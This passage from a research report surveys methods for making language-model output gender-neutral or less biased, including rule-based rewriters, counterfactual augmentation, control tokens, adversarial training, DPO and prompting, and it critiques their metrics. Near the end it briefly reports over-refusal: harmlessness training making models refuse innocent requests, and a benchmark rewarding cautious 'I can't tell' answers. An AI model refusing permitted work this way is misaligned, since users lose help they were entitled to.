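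The system looks up the noun in a dictionary of 315 pairs, finds the words that must agree with it, and changes their endings. Its rules found about 83% of the words that needed to change, and about 77% of the words they picked did need to change. Doyen and Todirascu checked the new endings and found that about 75% were correct.

They compared these rules with two models trained on the rules' output, and with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. They tested Claude with three kinds of prompt: one included the dictionary's replacement word, one omitted it, and one asked Claude to correct the rules' output. The table gives the results for 250 sentences from French Wikipedia. BLEU measures overlap with the reference, and 100 is a perfect match.

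| Rewriter | Word error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 12.61% | 80.7 |
| Rules | 4.03% | 92.1 |
| Trained model (T5) | 6.73% | 87.4 |
| Trained model (M2M100) | 6.57% | 88.2 |
| Claude with the dictionary word | 4.70% | 92.8 |
| Claude correcting the rules' output | 11.28% | 85.0 |
| Claude without the dictionary word | 13.87% | 80.2 |

Claude worked much better with the dictionary than alone. Without it, Claude's output was further from the reference than the unchanged text was. Some of its choices may have been acceptable alternatives, but many changed the meaning. In a sentence saying that the Swedish king Gustav Vasa owed money to the merchants of Lübeck, Claude replaced the word for merchants with "négoce", which means trade or business. In another case, Claude was supposed to correct the grammar of the rules' output but instead changed "rebellion" back to the masculine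 "rebels".

### Polish: adding feminine forms

In Polish, a fully neutral sentence about people is often impossible. Even "osoba" (person) is grammatically feminine. Polish writers who want to avoid the masculine generic often name both genders, as in "szli i szły" (the masculine and feminine forms of "they walked").

Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, trained models to write gender-inclusive Polish. Two people rewrote Polish texts by hand, including laws, news and stories, and a third reviewed the results. The resulting dataset, the Inclusive Polish Instruction Set (IPIS), has 23,532 proofreading examples for training and 5,278 for testing. About 78% of the changes put masculine and feminine forms side by side, and the rest use neutral or feminine expressions, so IPIS tests the use of paired forms much more than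 neutral rewriting.

The task requires judgement as well as grammar. A model has to change masculine nouns that refer to mixed groups but keep those that refer only to men. It must also keep "wujek" (uncle) and "komitet" (committee), which is grammatically masculine but does not refer to a person.

Wróblewska and Żuk scored only the words a model added to the original. Precision is the share of these words that also appear in the human version, and recall is the share of the human additions that the model also made. The table shows their results for Bielik-11B, a Polish language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The "guidelines" are a system prompt, a standing instruction that explains how to write inclusively.

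| Version of Bielik-11B | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 39.1 |
| Untuned, English guidelines | 1.73 | 15.34 | 3.11 | 55.8 |
| Tuned on IPIS | 72.68 | 65.09 | 68.68 | 95.2 |
| Tuned on IPIS, English guidelines | 58.67 | 59.24 | 58.95 | 94.8 |
| Tuned on IPIS, Polish guidelines | 32.09 | 57.58 | 41.22 | 91.8 |

The untuned model had an F1 of 0.52. Its low BLEU score suggests that it reworded a great deal, but almost never in the way the task required. With guidelines, it made about 15% of the right additions and many more wrong ones. After tuning, it made about 65% of the right additions, and nearly three quarters of the words it added were right.

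Adding guidelines to the tuned model made it worse, and with the Polish version F1 fell by 27 points. Wróblewska and Żuk suggest that the model had already learned the behaviour and no longer needed guidelines, which would explain the lack of improvement but not the drop. Precision fell much more than recall, so the model was evidently adding many words that were not in the human references. Some of these words may have been valid, because Polish usually offers several inclusive phrasings and the references contain at most two.

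Tuning reduced the model's general ability only slightly. Its accuracy on 18,800 Polish exam-style questions from many subjects fell from 56.56% to 55.74%.

Other languages with grammatical gender cause similar difficulties. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), models translating from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek could recognise when a neutral translation was appropriate but could not produce one consistently. *MORPHOGEN* (2026) tests the simpler task of switching a first-person sentence to the opposite gender in French, Arabic and Hindi, and 15 models still showed significant gaps. An English rewriter's low error rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would work in these languages.

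### Why a rewrite that changes nothing can score well

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures the percentages of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference text. It combines the four percentages into one score and lowers it if the output is shorter than the reference.

Neutral rewriting changes only a few words, so unchanged text already shares most of its words with the reference. For example, if the reference is "The nurse will call you in when they are ready", a program that leaves "she is" in place and one that drops the pronoun both match most of it.

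| Output | BLEU | Word error rate | Gendered pronouns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse will call you in when she is ready" | 66 | 20% | 1 |
| "The nurse will call you in when ready" | 68 | 20% | 0 |

The two programs score almost the same, even though the first changed nothing and the second produced a good neutral sentence. In a 40-word text with the same two words left unchanged, the first program's BLEU would rise to about 91. This is close to the 90.32 that Sun and colleagues measured for the original gendered sentences.

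A BLEU score is informative only when compared with the score for unchanged text. In the *GeNRe* test, Claude without the dictionary averaged 82.8 across Wikipedia and speeches from the European Parliament, only one point above the 81.8 for unchanged sentences. Another measure is the share of the original word error rate that a rewriter removes. Sun and colleagues' rules removed 95% of it, and *GeNRe*'s rules removed 68% on Wikipedia, a much clearer difference than the one between their BLEU scores of 99.6 and 92.1.

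In the Polish results, BLEU responded little to inclusive wording. The Polish guidelines lowered the tuned model's F1 by 27 points but its BLEU by only 3.4. Wróblewska and Żuk found a similar mismatch when a person rated translations into Polish from 1 to 5. From the translations with the lowest BLEU to those with the highest, the average rating for completeness rose from 1.33 to 4.05, while the rating for inclusive wording rose only from 3.58 to 4.25.

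### Human ratings of meaning

Overlap scores can't show whether a rewrite keeps the meaning, so some researchers ask people, as in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026). A neuron is a small unit inside a model that outputs a number for each piece of text. The researchers ran sentences with feminine, masculine and neutral wording through two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and identified the neurons that responded most distinctly to one kind of wording. Most of these neurons were in the first few layers.

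They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form. For a neutral rewrite, they switched off the feminine and masculine neurons and left the neutral ones on. Two people rated 200 rewrites made with this method and 200 made with the prompt alone.

| Share of rewrites | Prompt alone, rater 1 | Prompt alone, rater 2 | Neurons off, rater 1 | Neurons off, rater 2 |
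|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the main idea | 98.0% | 93.4% | 100% | 85.9% |
| Had the requested gender form | 85.4% | 86.9% | 99.0% | 94.4% |

Both raters found that the method produced the requested form more often, but they disagreed about its effect on meaning. One rater saw no loss, while the other thought that about one rewrite in seven lost the main idea. You et al. suggest that the method sometimes changes the phrasing in ways that only some readers regard as a change in meaning. With two raters, it is hard to say which view is more typical.

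The ratings combine all three target forms, but the method seems to have worked least well for neutral wording. In word counts, switching off the gendered neurons raised the share of neutral words by 0.22 percentage points in one of four tests. In the other three, the share stayed the same or fell slightly. The method may therefore be better at producing wording in a chosen gender than at removing gender.

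### The LT-EDI 2026 shared task

*Gender Inclusive Language Generation* (2026) announced a shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same data. The task called for systems that make text in English, German, Spanish, Tamil and Kannada inclusive while preserving its meaning and fluency. It was part of LT-EDI, a workshop on language technology and equality.

In *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026) describe their English entry, a fine-tuned model that scored 80% and placed third among nine teams. A language model graded each rewrite on whether it removed assumptions about gender, whether it used neutral terms, and whether it was fluent and kept the meaning. Human experts checked some of the grades.

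This kind of grading avoids BLEU's main weakness, because a judge can accept both "when ready" and "when they are ready". But the entry scored exactly 80% on all three points. Unless this is a coincidence, the judge probably gave each rewrite much the same grade on every point, so we can't tell from the scores whether the failures came from leftover gendered wording or from lost meaning.

### How rewrites change the meaning

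The failures in this section often leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning, which makes them harder to notice than grammatical mistakes. Several would pass as successes in a test that only counts gendered words.

Singular "they" can make it unclear who is doing what. One sentence in the 2023 test of GPT-3.5 Turbo reads "They advised them to give up smoking, but they wouldn't listen". Each pronoun could refer to one person or several, and readers must use common sense to connect the last "they" to the smoker. A rewriter could make this clear by repeating a noun, such as "the patient", but a rule that replaces one pronoun at a time cannot.

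Language models can also mistake singular "they" for a plural. Kotek and colleagues found several cases when they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to make short texts funnier. One text used "they" for a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, and the model changed him to "the Jacksons". It also changed a roofer called "they" to "these guys", and one bad journalist to several journalists. A correct neutral pronoun may therefore cause an error when a model later rewrites the text.

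Sun and colleagues tested their rules on a headline about the manager of Manchester United, whose failure to reach the top four "could cost him his job". The rules changed "him his job" to "them their job", and the researchers marked the result correct because the task was to make every pronoun neutral. In a chatbot's reply about a particular man, such over-neutralisation would be unnecessary and could confuse the reader. Language models make similar mistakes. In a study by You and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B wrote neutral versions of gendered sentences, and the researchers checked different prompts on 100 examples. The best prompt was right 96% of the time, and most of its errors were small over-neutralisations.

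Other rewrites lose facts unrelated to gender. In a sentence about an army that regretted the loss of an armoured vehicle that soldiers had destroyed, *GeNRe*'s rules replaced "soldiers" with "the army". In the new version, the army itself destroyed the vehicle. Collective nouns are especially prone to this error because a group and its members can do different things.

A rewrite can also extend a stereotype to everyone. The clearest example comes from Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan's entry in another part of the LT-EDI competition, where systems had to answer a biased statement with a polite counter-argument. Instead of word replacement, they used activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it writes. They recorded these numbers for pairs of biased and neutral sentences, calculated the main direction in which the two kinds differed, and then shifted the numbers in Gemma-3-4B,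 a small Google model, in the neutral direction.

Given "Boys are careless", the model wrote "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility." The accusation now applies to everybody. A simple word replacement could have the same effect by turning "boys" into "people". This removes the claim that boys are worse than girls, which is some improvement, but it replaces one unfounded generalisation with a broader one instead of challenging it.

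Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan sorted all 47 of their outputs by the main thing that went wrong.

| Problem | Outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed more of the sentence than necessary | 25 | "Science" became "STEM fields" |
| Replaced a trait with a related one | 11 | "Naive" became "innocence and vulnerability" |
| Kept the stereotype and applied it to everyone | 5 | "Boys are careless" |
| Turned into general commentary | 4 | A claim about women and kitchens became a remark about autonomy |
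| Repeated itself or ran words together | 2 | "exhibitimpulsivenessandheedcaution" |

The categories overlap. For example, "Girls are naive" became a statement that people of all genders possess innocence and vulnerability. The researchers counted this as a related trait, but it also spreads a stereotype to everyone. Every output began with "People of all gender identities", which would soon annoy a chatbot's users. On the competition's scale, the entry scored about 85% for politeness and for responding to the context but only 65% for quality and relevance, and it came sixth of seven teams.

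### Gendered words added during ordinary rewriting

Models can also add gender even when the instruction doesn't involve gender. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did this in the *ProText* tests, where Kotek and colleagues asked them to rewrite 640 short texts as journalism or make them funnier. One hundred native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote the original texts.

One text mentioned a social worker without any pronoun. Gemini's humorous version called the social worker "the nice lady" and used "her". Another text used "they" for a Mrs. Thompson in both the narration and a quotation. GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" in the narration but kept it in the quotation. For people whose job or name suggested no gender, the models added "he" more often than "she". The models added or changed gender more often for people with titles such as "Mrs." or family terms such as "husband"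 than for people identified by occupation.

Some gendered additions came from assumptions about couples. When a text said that Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o wrote "her husband", which implies that only a woman can have a husband. The models also assigned a gender to the writers of the texts. One writer, who had accidentally hunted in a national park, was described as a hunter who "found himself" in an argument with a warden. These cases, which did not concern the main person in the text, made up 2.2% of the data.

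Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But many chatbots rewrite their drafts to change the length or tone, and any such step can put back gendered words that a rewriter has removed. A developer who uses word replacement should therefore run it last, or check the reply again after every later edit.

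## Experiments that train dialogue models on balanced data

Training a chatbot's model on more balanced conversations should make it less likely to produce gendered words, which would leave a rewriter less to correct. Researchers tested this on small dialogue models between 2019 and 2023. They usually reduced the number of gendered words, but some methods treated men and women equally only by making the replies worse for both.

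### Three ways to rebalance LIGHT

Dinan and colleagues chose LIGHT, the collection of fantasy dialogues, because it had the highest male share (73.4%) of the six collections they measured. The share was 69.76% in a set of Reddit conversations, 59.04% in Daily Dialog, and 50.05% in ConvAI2, in which people chat as a person described in a short profile. LIGHT also had 258 male characters and 159 female ones, and its character sheets mentioned men nearly three times as often as women.

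A model trained on LIGHT exaggerated the imbalance. The researchers compared its replies with those people had written in the same conversations. Where the human reply contained only female words, the model still produced male words nearly 78% of the time. After one character introduced herself as Abigail, the model replied "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

Dinan and colleagues tried three remedies. CDA, which adds gender-swapped copies of the dialogues, takes the least human effort because a program can do all the swapping with a list of word pairs. If the original text calls 70 nurses "she" and 10 "he", the enlarged text has 80 of each, so the model has no statistical reason to favour "she" after "nurse". The rest of the dialogue stays the same, so CDA doesn't give the characters more interesting things to do. For example, if a wife spends her days cooking and cleaning,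 the copy has a husband who does the same.

The researchers also paid people to write new dialogues. Workers first rewrote existing character sheets for the opposite gender, turning a king into a queen, for example. They then invented new characters, with a female adventurer as one of the examples. The instructions asked for diverse characters without stereotypes, but the workers still created three times as many male characters as female ones, and the researchers excluded these male characters. This produced 2,629 new character sheets. Workers then played these characters, with instructions to assume gender equality, and wrote 507 new dialogues containing 6,658 utterances, about 6% of the size of the original dataset.

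The third remedy assigned a control token to each of four groups of replies, based on whether they contained male words, female words, both or neither. Of the human replies in the test set, 60.65% contained no gendered words, 27.21% only male words, 7.61% only female words and 4.63% both.

### What each remedy added

The researchers trained one model with each remedy and one with all three. Each remedy alone improved the percentage of gendered words, the male share and the word overlap with the human reply, but the combination did best. The new dialogues alone did not match it, so extra data does not explain its advantage. The two models with control tokens came closest to the gender ratio in the human replies.

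That last comparison favoured control tokens, however. For each test conversation, the models that used them received the marker that matched the human reply, which indicated whether to use male or female words. A chatbot in use has no human reply to match, so its operator has to choose the marker and would probably pick "neither" for everything.

By changing the marker, the operator could radically change the gendered wording, with only small differences in overlap with the human replies. The original model's 20 most common content words included "king" and "knight" but no female word. With the marker for female words only, the combined model's list included "queen", "miss", "she" and "woman".

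The combined model was also less offensive. An automatic classifier flagged 14.25% of the original model's replies as offensive, compared with 10.37% of the combined model's and 13.0% of human replies. For a human test, the researchers collected 100 conversations and set the combined model to the "neither" marker. Evaluators found it significantly harder to guess the speaker's gender than with the original model, and they found the two equally engaging. Neutral replies therefore need not be boring, at least in a fantasy game. The test is weaker evidence about bias, because evaluators judged how recognisable the speaker's gender was, and a chatbot can hide its character's gender and still express a stereotype.

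### Control tokens in a general chatbot

Lau (2021), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Dialogue Generation*, tried control tokens on everyday conversation. She used the smallest, 90-million-parameter version of Blender, a Facebook chatbot. She took the base model that Facebook had fine-tuned to make Blender and fine-tuned it on the same four sets of conversations with control tokens added. The table shows how many of its replies to 2,000 ConvAI2 conversations contained at least one gendered word.

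| Version | Replies with a female word | Replies with a male word |
|---|---|---|
| Original Blender | 5.25% | 7.90% |
| Control tokens, "neither" marker | 2.10% | 1.40% |
| Control tokens, no marker | 1.80% | 1.60% |
| Control tokens, "female only" marker | 57.65% | 1.45% |
| Control tokens, "male only" marker | 1.75% | 49.55% |

The "neither" marker removed well over half of the gendered replies. Fluency barely suffered, as perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose only from 11.41 to 11.75. The model also avoided gendered words when given no marker, probably because training had tied those words to the other markers. A version with 2.7 billion parameters that a Facebook team had trained earlier responded similarly to the markers.

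Lau's counts also improve when the model avoids a gendered word that would have been correct, so over-neutralisation would look like success.

Lau also tried to control stereotypes directly. She took sentences from StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated continuations of a short context, and gave each kind its own marker. The effect on gender stereotypes was about two percentage points, but the test had only 60 examples, too few to support a conclusion. StereoSet's data is also poor, though it is still used for training in debiasing experiments. One context is about a Ukrainian woman, but both the stereotyped and the anti-stereotyped continuations describe a man whose nationality is unstated.

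### Equal treatment and worse replies

A chatbot can also show bias by responding differently to messages about men and women. Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, tested this with 300,000 pairs of Twitter messages that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she". They call a model fair on a measure, such as the rate of offensive replies, if its average is the same for both versions, even if that average is poor.

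A generative model trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges gave offensive replies to 36.8% of messages about men and 40.1% of messages about women. Its replies to messages about women also contained 62.5% more family words, such as "wedding", while the difference in career words could be due to chance. A second model, which only chose replies from 500,000 existing tweets, had a similar gap, with offensive replies to 21.1% of messages about men and 23.8% of messages about women. Choosing replies from human-written text therefore does not prevent bias unless someone has checked the text.

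To close such gaps, Liu, Dacon and colleagues proposed CDA and embedding regularisation. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Embedding regularisation adds a penalty during training that grows with the difference between the embeddings of paired words, such as "he" and "she", so training makes them more similar. Once the embeddings are nearly identical, the model can hardly distinguish the two words, so it gives the same reply to both.

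Some of the same researchers soon argued, in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), that both methods encourage identical, dull replies and can produce nonsense such as "he gave birth to a baby". Their alternative, Debiased-Chat, is designed to remove prejudice while keeping legitimate signs of gender, such as "she" or "actress", whereas Dinan and colleagues wanted replies that reveal no gender.

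Debiased-Chat uses adversarial training, in which two networks train against each other. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect sentences that mention only one gender and discard any that are offensive, strongly emotional or contain career or family words. They treat the remaining sentences as unbiased.
2. A network compresses each of these sentences into numbers and learns to split the numbers into two groups. A classifier should be able to recognise the gender from one group, which holds the legitimate signs of gender, and should fail to recognise it from the other, which holds the rest of the content.
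3. The dialogue model writes replies, and the network splits each one in the same way. One classifier keeps learning to guess the gender from the rest of the content. The dialogue model keeps learning to write replies that defeat this classifier but still contain legitimate signs of gender.
4. In between, the dialogue model practises on conversations without gendered words, which preserves its general ability. Training stops when the model passes a fairness test.

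The split was imperfect, since a classifier could still guess the gender correctly from the supposedly gender-free numbers 68% of the time on Twitter data and 60% on Reddit data. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than chance, which understates the Twitter result.

They then compared all the methods on Twitter conversations and on Reddit discussions of films. In the table, BLEU counts single words shared with the human reply. Variety is the number of different word pairs as a percentage of all the words the model wrote.

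| Data and method | Offensive replies, men | Offensive replies, women | BLEU | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: original | 17.5% | 22.3% | 7.40 | 2.90% |
| Twitter: CDA | 30.8% | 32.1% | 7.15 | 1.28% |
| Twitter: embedding regularisation | 24.1% | 24.1% | 6.90 | 1.91% |
| Twitter: Debiased-Chat | 12.8% | 13.3% | 7.65 | 3.46% |
| Reddit: original | 21.3% | 27.3% | 11.92 | 0.51% |
| Reddit: CDA | 38.3% | 52.9% | 11.39 | 0.30% |
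| Reddit: embedding regularisation | 48.1% | 48.1% | 12.04 | 0.83% |
| Reddit: Debiased-Chat | 17.4% | 17.8% | 12.79 | 0.92% |

On Reddit, the model with embedding regularisation passed the fairness test almost perfectly, giving offensive replies to 48% of messages about either gender, but the original model had lower rates for both. CDA narrowed the gap between genders on Twitter but raised the rate of offensive replies to messages about men from 17.5% to 30.8%. On Reddit, it more than doubled the gap.

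CDA can spread insults because, for each rude reply about a woman in the training data, it adds a copy about a man. Copying alone should bring the two rates together between their original values, so it does not explain why both rose above those values. The loss of variety may be part of the reason, since one rude stock phrase can raise the rate considerably in a model that keeps repeating itself.

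CDA reduced variety on both datasets, which supports the complaint about dull replies. Embedding regularisation reduced variety on Twitter but increased it on Reddit, so the complaint is only partly supported for that method. Its worse fault was misgendering. Given a message about a sick boy, the model replied "I don't think she is". A model that cannot distinguish "he" from "she" in a message will not reliably use the right pronoun in its reply.

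Debiased-Chat did best on most of these measures, but the comparison favoured it. Its training data excluded exactly the features that the fairness test counted, and its training ended only once it passed such a test. The other two methods had neither advantage. Its replies also show how much the results depend on which gendered wording the researchers regard as legitimate. In response to the sick boy it wrote "He is a very handsome man", and in response to a sick girl it twice wrote that she was a beautiful woman. Liu, Wang and colleagues present these as good examples of gender-specific wording. Neither reply mentions the illness, and many readers would call the comments on appearance stereotypical.

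### Religion, race, age and appearance

The Twitter study also covered race, but only by replacing standard English with words that the researchers associated with African American English. Their list pairs "this" with "dis", and "very good" with "supafly". The test may therefore measure how a model reacts to slang more than how it reacts to race.

*RedditBias* (2021) used real Reddit comments about social groups, which annotators labelled for bias concerning gender, race, sexual orientation and religion. For religion, it compared Jews and Muslims separately with Christians. It adapted four debiasing methods and measured both the model's bias and its dialogue ability, to check whether a method reduced bias only by making the model worse at dialogue.

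*CHBias* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2023) followed this design in Chinese and added age and appearance bias. The researchers searched the social network Weibo for posts that combined a group with a negative trait, such as "old people" with "stubborn". For each of four categories, they kept 1,200 posts that all three annotators labelled as biased. For the test, they replaced the group in each post, for example "older sister" with "older brother", and measured the model's perplexity on both versions. They summarised the difference as a t-value, where zero means no difference and values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

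One study tested five debiasing methods on two small Chinese dialogue models. Ordinary counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) swaps group words, while a variant swaps trait words, for example replacing "stubborn" with "easygoing". "Hard debiasing" penalises embeddings of trait words that lie along the direction separating the two groups.

| Model and method | Gender | Sexual orientation | Age | Appearance |
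|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDial-GPT, original | -2.51 | 4.28 | 2.74 | -0.94 |
| CDial-GPT, group words swapped | -0.22 | 0.11 | -0.25 | 0.05 |
| CDial-GPT, trait words swapped | -1.74 | 0.65 | -0.43 | -0.55 |
| CDial-GPT, hard debiasing | -2.12 | -6.10 | -0.63 | 1.27 |
| EVA2.0, original | 1.48 | 3.04 | -2.30 | 3.28 |
| EVA2.0, group words swapped | 0.37 | -0.79 | -0.17 | 0.28 |
| EVA2.0, trait words swapped | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
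| EVA2.0, hard debiasing | 1.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 | -2.59 |

CDA brought every bias value close to zero, so it can work well beyond gender. Hard debiasing sometimes overcorrected, as with sexual orientation in CDial-GPT, where it turned a bias of 4.28 into a larger one in the opposite direction. Before debiasing, CDial-GPT had a significant gender bias but no significant appearance bias, and EVA2.0 had the reverse. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model with little gender bias has little bias of other kinds.

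Human evaluation showed a smaller improvement than the t-values did. Three annotators judged replies to 100 biased posts and rated 21% of the original CDial-GPT's replies as biased. After CDA for sexual orientation, the t-value was almost zero, but 19% of replies were still biased. This may be partly because the 100 posts covered all four bias categories, while each model was trained to reduce only one. With so few posts, a change of a few percentage points could also be due to chance. CDA for gender produced the largest drop for CDial-GPT, from 21% to 12%.

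Zhao and colleagues conclude that debiasing hardly affects the quality of the conversation. That fits the results for EVA2.0, whose BLEU score fell from 4.31 to about 3.8 after CDA, but not those for CDial-GPT, whose score fell from an already low 1.15 to between 0.39 and 0.69. The variety of CDial-GPT's responses also fell by almost half after CDA for sexual orientation.

### Faulty swaps and learned replacements

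CDA depends on the quality of its dictionary. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) show errors that a widely used dictionary introduced into short biographies. In one biography changed from a woman's to a man's, "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy", because the degree names were treated as words for an unmarried man and a male ruler. The dictionary also lacked "himself" and "herself", so when a programmer named Laura was changed to Anthony, the text kept the phrase "after teaching herself some Python".

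Names are a separate difficulty. If a program changes "she" to "he" but leaves "Laura", the new sentence is odd. Some researchers skip all sentences with names, which loses data. Others replace names with a placeholder, but real conversations contain names, so the model can still learn to associate them with gender. The dictionary that Tokpo and Calders tested pairs male and female first names by how common they are. It had no counterpart for "Mark", so the name stayed the same when "he" became "she".

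Tokpo and Calders trained a model to do the swapping. They first swapped words in their texts with the dictionary, then used a language model to find words that looked out of place, such as "Spinster". A second model replaced these words based on the context, and a classifier discarded texts whose gender had not changed. They then trained a generator on the cleaned pairs and used another classifier to check that its output had the intended gender.

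The cleaning was essential, since a generator trained on the raw dictionary output changed the gender correctly in only 66% of the biographies, compared with 99% for the full system. Among neutral rewriters, by contrast, a model trained on the output of rules sometimes made fewer mistakes than the rules themselves. Training on a program's output seems to work when the program's mistakes are rare and irregular, and this dictionary's mistakes were probably too systematic.

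The learned generator fixed many errors but reduced bias only slightly more than the dictionary in one test and less in another. The researchers trained classifiers on the swapped texts and measured how much the rate of correct positive answers differed between texts about men and about women. For predicting jobs from biographies, the difference was 0.105 with the original texts, 0.045 with the dictionary and 0.043 with the generator. For detecting toxic comments, the differences were 0.940, 0.021 and 0.039, respectively. The researchers had deliberately made both datasets more biased, so improvements would not be this large on ordinary text.

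The generator also changed details unrelated to gender. It turned a woman's bachelor's degree in nursing into a man's master's degree, and "couldn't read an article" into "didn't even read an article". Such errors are harder to spot than an ungrammatical word swap because the sentences are fluent. The PANDA perturber (2022), another learned generator, was trained on rewrites by people and covers race and age as well as gender.

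### Self-debiasing while the model writes

Lau also tested self-debiasing, which Schick and colleagues devised to make a model avoid toxic text without further training. At each step, the program calculates the probability of every possible next word twice, once with the normal input and once with an added description of the unwanted behaviour, such as a statement that the following text is sexist. It then reduces the normal probability of the words that the description made more probable.

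If the description raises a word's probability by d, the program multiplies the word's normal probability by e^(-λd), where λ sets the strength of the reduction. For example, if the description raises an insult's probability from 10% to 15%, d is 0.05. The program then lowers the normal 10% to about 6.1% with λ = 10, or about 0.8% with λ = 50, before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

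Lau showed chatbots sexist tweets, asked whether the tweets were acceptable, and used a classifier to detect whether the replies agreed. Self-debiasing at λ = 50 lowered agreement from 43.75% to 34.9% for the model with control tokens. It did not help the original Blender, whose agreement was 20.6% before and 21.2% after.

These figures suggest that replies from the model with control tokens, which used far fewer gendered words, agreed with sexist tweets about twice as often as the original model's. But the classifier matched Lau's own judgement on only 39% of Blender's replies, barely better than guessing among three options, and on 70% of the other model's. The comparison is therefore too weak to establish that control tokens caused the agreement, but it is a reason to measure both gendered wording and agreement with sexist statements.

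Changing the chatbot's description of itself can also have a large effect. In an experiment that Lau describes, Sheng and colleagues asked Blender for the name of a person in a given occupation. Without a persona, 29% of its replies avoided assigning a gender to the worker. This rose to 79% when the input described the chatbot as a man and to 92% when it described the chatbot as transgender.

### Prompting and preference training on newer models

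Today's chatbots are thousands of times larger than these models and follow written instructions, but CDA is still used. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists it as a primary way to balance training data, and *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) develops it further. Language models can now write the counterfactual examples, which should avoid the crudest errors made by swapping words from a dictionary.

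Developers can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer training method in which each example contains a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. DPO suits the loop of detection and replacement well because the chatbot's draft can serve as the rejected reply and the corrected version as the preferred one. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a rewriter this way. The preferred versions were sentences that people had edited, and GPT-4 wrote additional counterfactual examples.

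*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with training on seven chat models. One test, BBQ, asks questions whose answers are not in the context. For example, it describes two people in an office, one who jogs and one who uses a wheelchair, and asks which of them is productive. The other, FairMT-Bench, scores the last reply in a five-turn conversation. The "bias-free score" is the percentage of replies that the judges do not consider biased. The table gives averages for the six models that the researchers could both prompt and train.

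| Method | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Prompt: warning about bias | 63.9% | 92.0% |
| Prompt: check and redo the reply | 79.0% | 89.7% |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Prompt: reason step by step to avoid bias | 85.5% | 96.2% |
| Fine-tuning on anti-stereotyped replies | 51.4% | 74.8% |
| DPO | 58.0% | 77.4% |
| Task vector | 71.3% | 73.7% |

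Prompting clearly did better than training. When the researchers tested five sizes of one model, prompting worked better as size increased, while the training methods worked about equally well at every size. Rewriting the question worked less well in long conversations, where it sometimes changed what the user had asked.

However, the score is lenient because it treats refusals as unbiased. In BBQ, it also treats answers that reverse the stereotype as unbiased, such as naming the wheelchair user as the productive one. A chatbot that always answered "I can't tell" would score 100%, because Xu and colleagues left out the BBQ questions whose context contains the answer. Some of prompting's advantage may therefore come from making chatbots more cautious. The older fairness test had a similar weakness, since a model could pass it by being equally rude to everyone.

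*BiasFreeBench* does not include CDA. Its nearest equivalent is fine-tuning on anti-stereotyped replies, which made little difference. This result is weak evidence against balanced data in general, because the training examples came from StereoSet, which has the faults Lau describes. The examples also replace one unfounded assumption with another. In one, the model learns to continue a sentence about a physicist by describing a young woman, although nothing in the sentence indicates the physicist's gender.

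A strong correction can still damage a model, as it did in the older experiments. In the task vector method, developers train a copy of the model to be biased, calculate how its parameters changed, and subtract that change from the original. This was the most effective training method on BBQ, but it reduced accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning by 13 to 34 percentage points in the four models tested. Fine-tuning and DPO changed that accuracy by at most two points.

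Xu and colleagues found DPO more effective than fine-tuning in most cases, but *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite with Llama 3.1 8B. A possible reason is that DPO teaches a model to prefer one reply to another rather than to satisfy an exact rule about its wording.

It is also uncertain whether training against one kind of bias helps with others. In *BiasFreeBench*, DPO on gender examples alone worked about as well across nine kinds of bias as DPO on examples of all nine. The *CHBias* results suggest more caution, since the best method varied by bias category and by model. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) also uses DPO on gender examples alone to look for effects on other biases.

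*Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no prompt-based method consistently stopped a model's existing biases from carrying over into its answers. With one method, Llama 3 70B rewrote every sentence and never answered the question. The wording of the prompt also matters. Step-by-step reasoning worked best for Xu and colleagues, whose prompt told the model to avoid bias. However, *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that asking for such reasoning without further guidance can make replies more biased.

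The choice also depends on access to the model and the computation required. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that CDA and DPO require access to the model's parameters, and that training for harmlessness can make a model refuse innocent requests. A prompt doesn't require this access but must be included in every conversation, and methods that check or rewrite a reply must run the model at least once more for each reply. Newer studies mostly compare all these approaches. *Debias It Yourself* (2026), for example, compares its own method with two prompting methods, six training methods and three that correct the output while the model writes, using models of up to 70 billion parameters.

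## Experiments that fine-tune models on gender-neutral text

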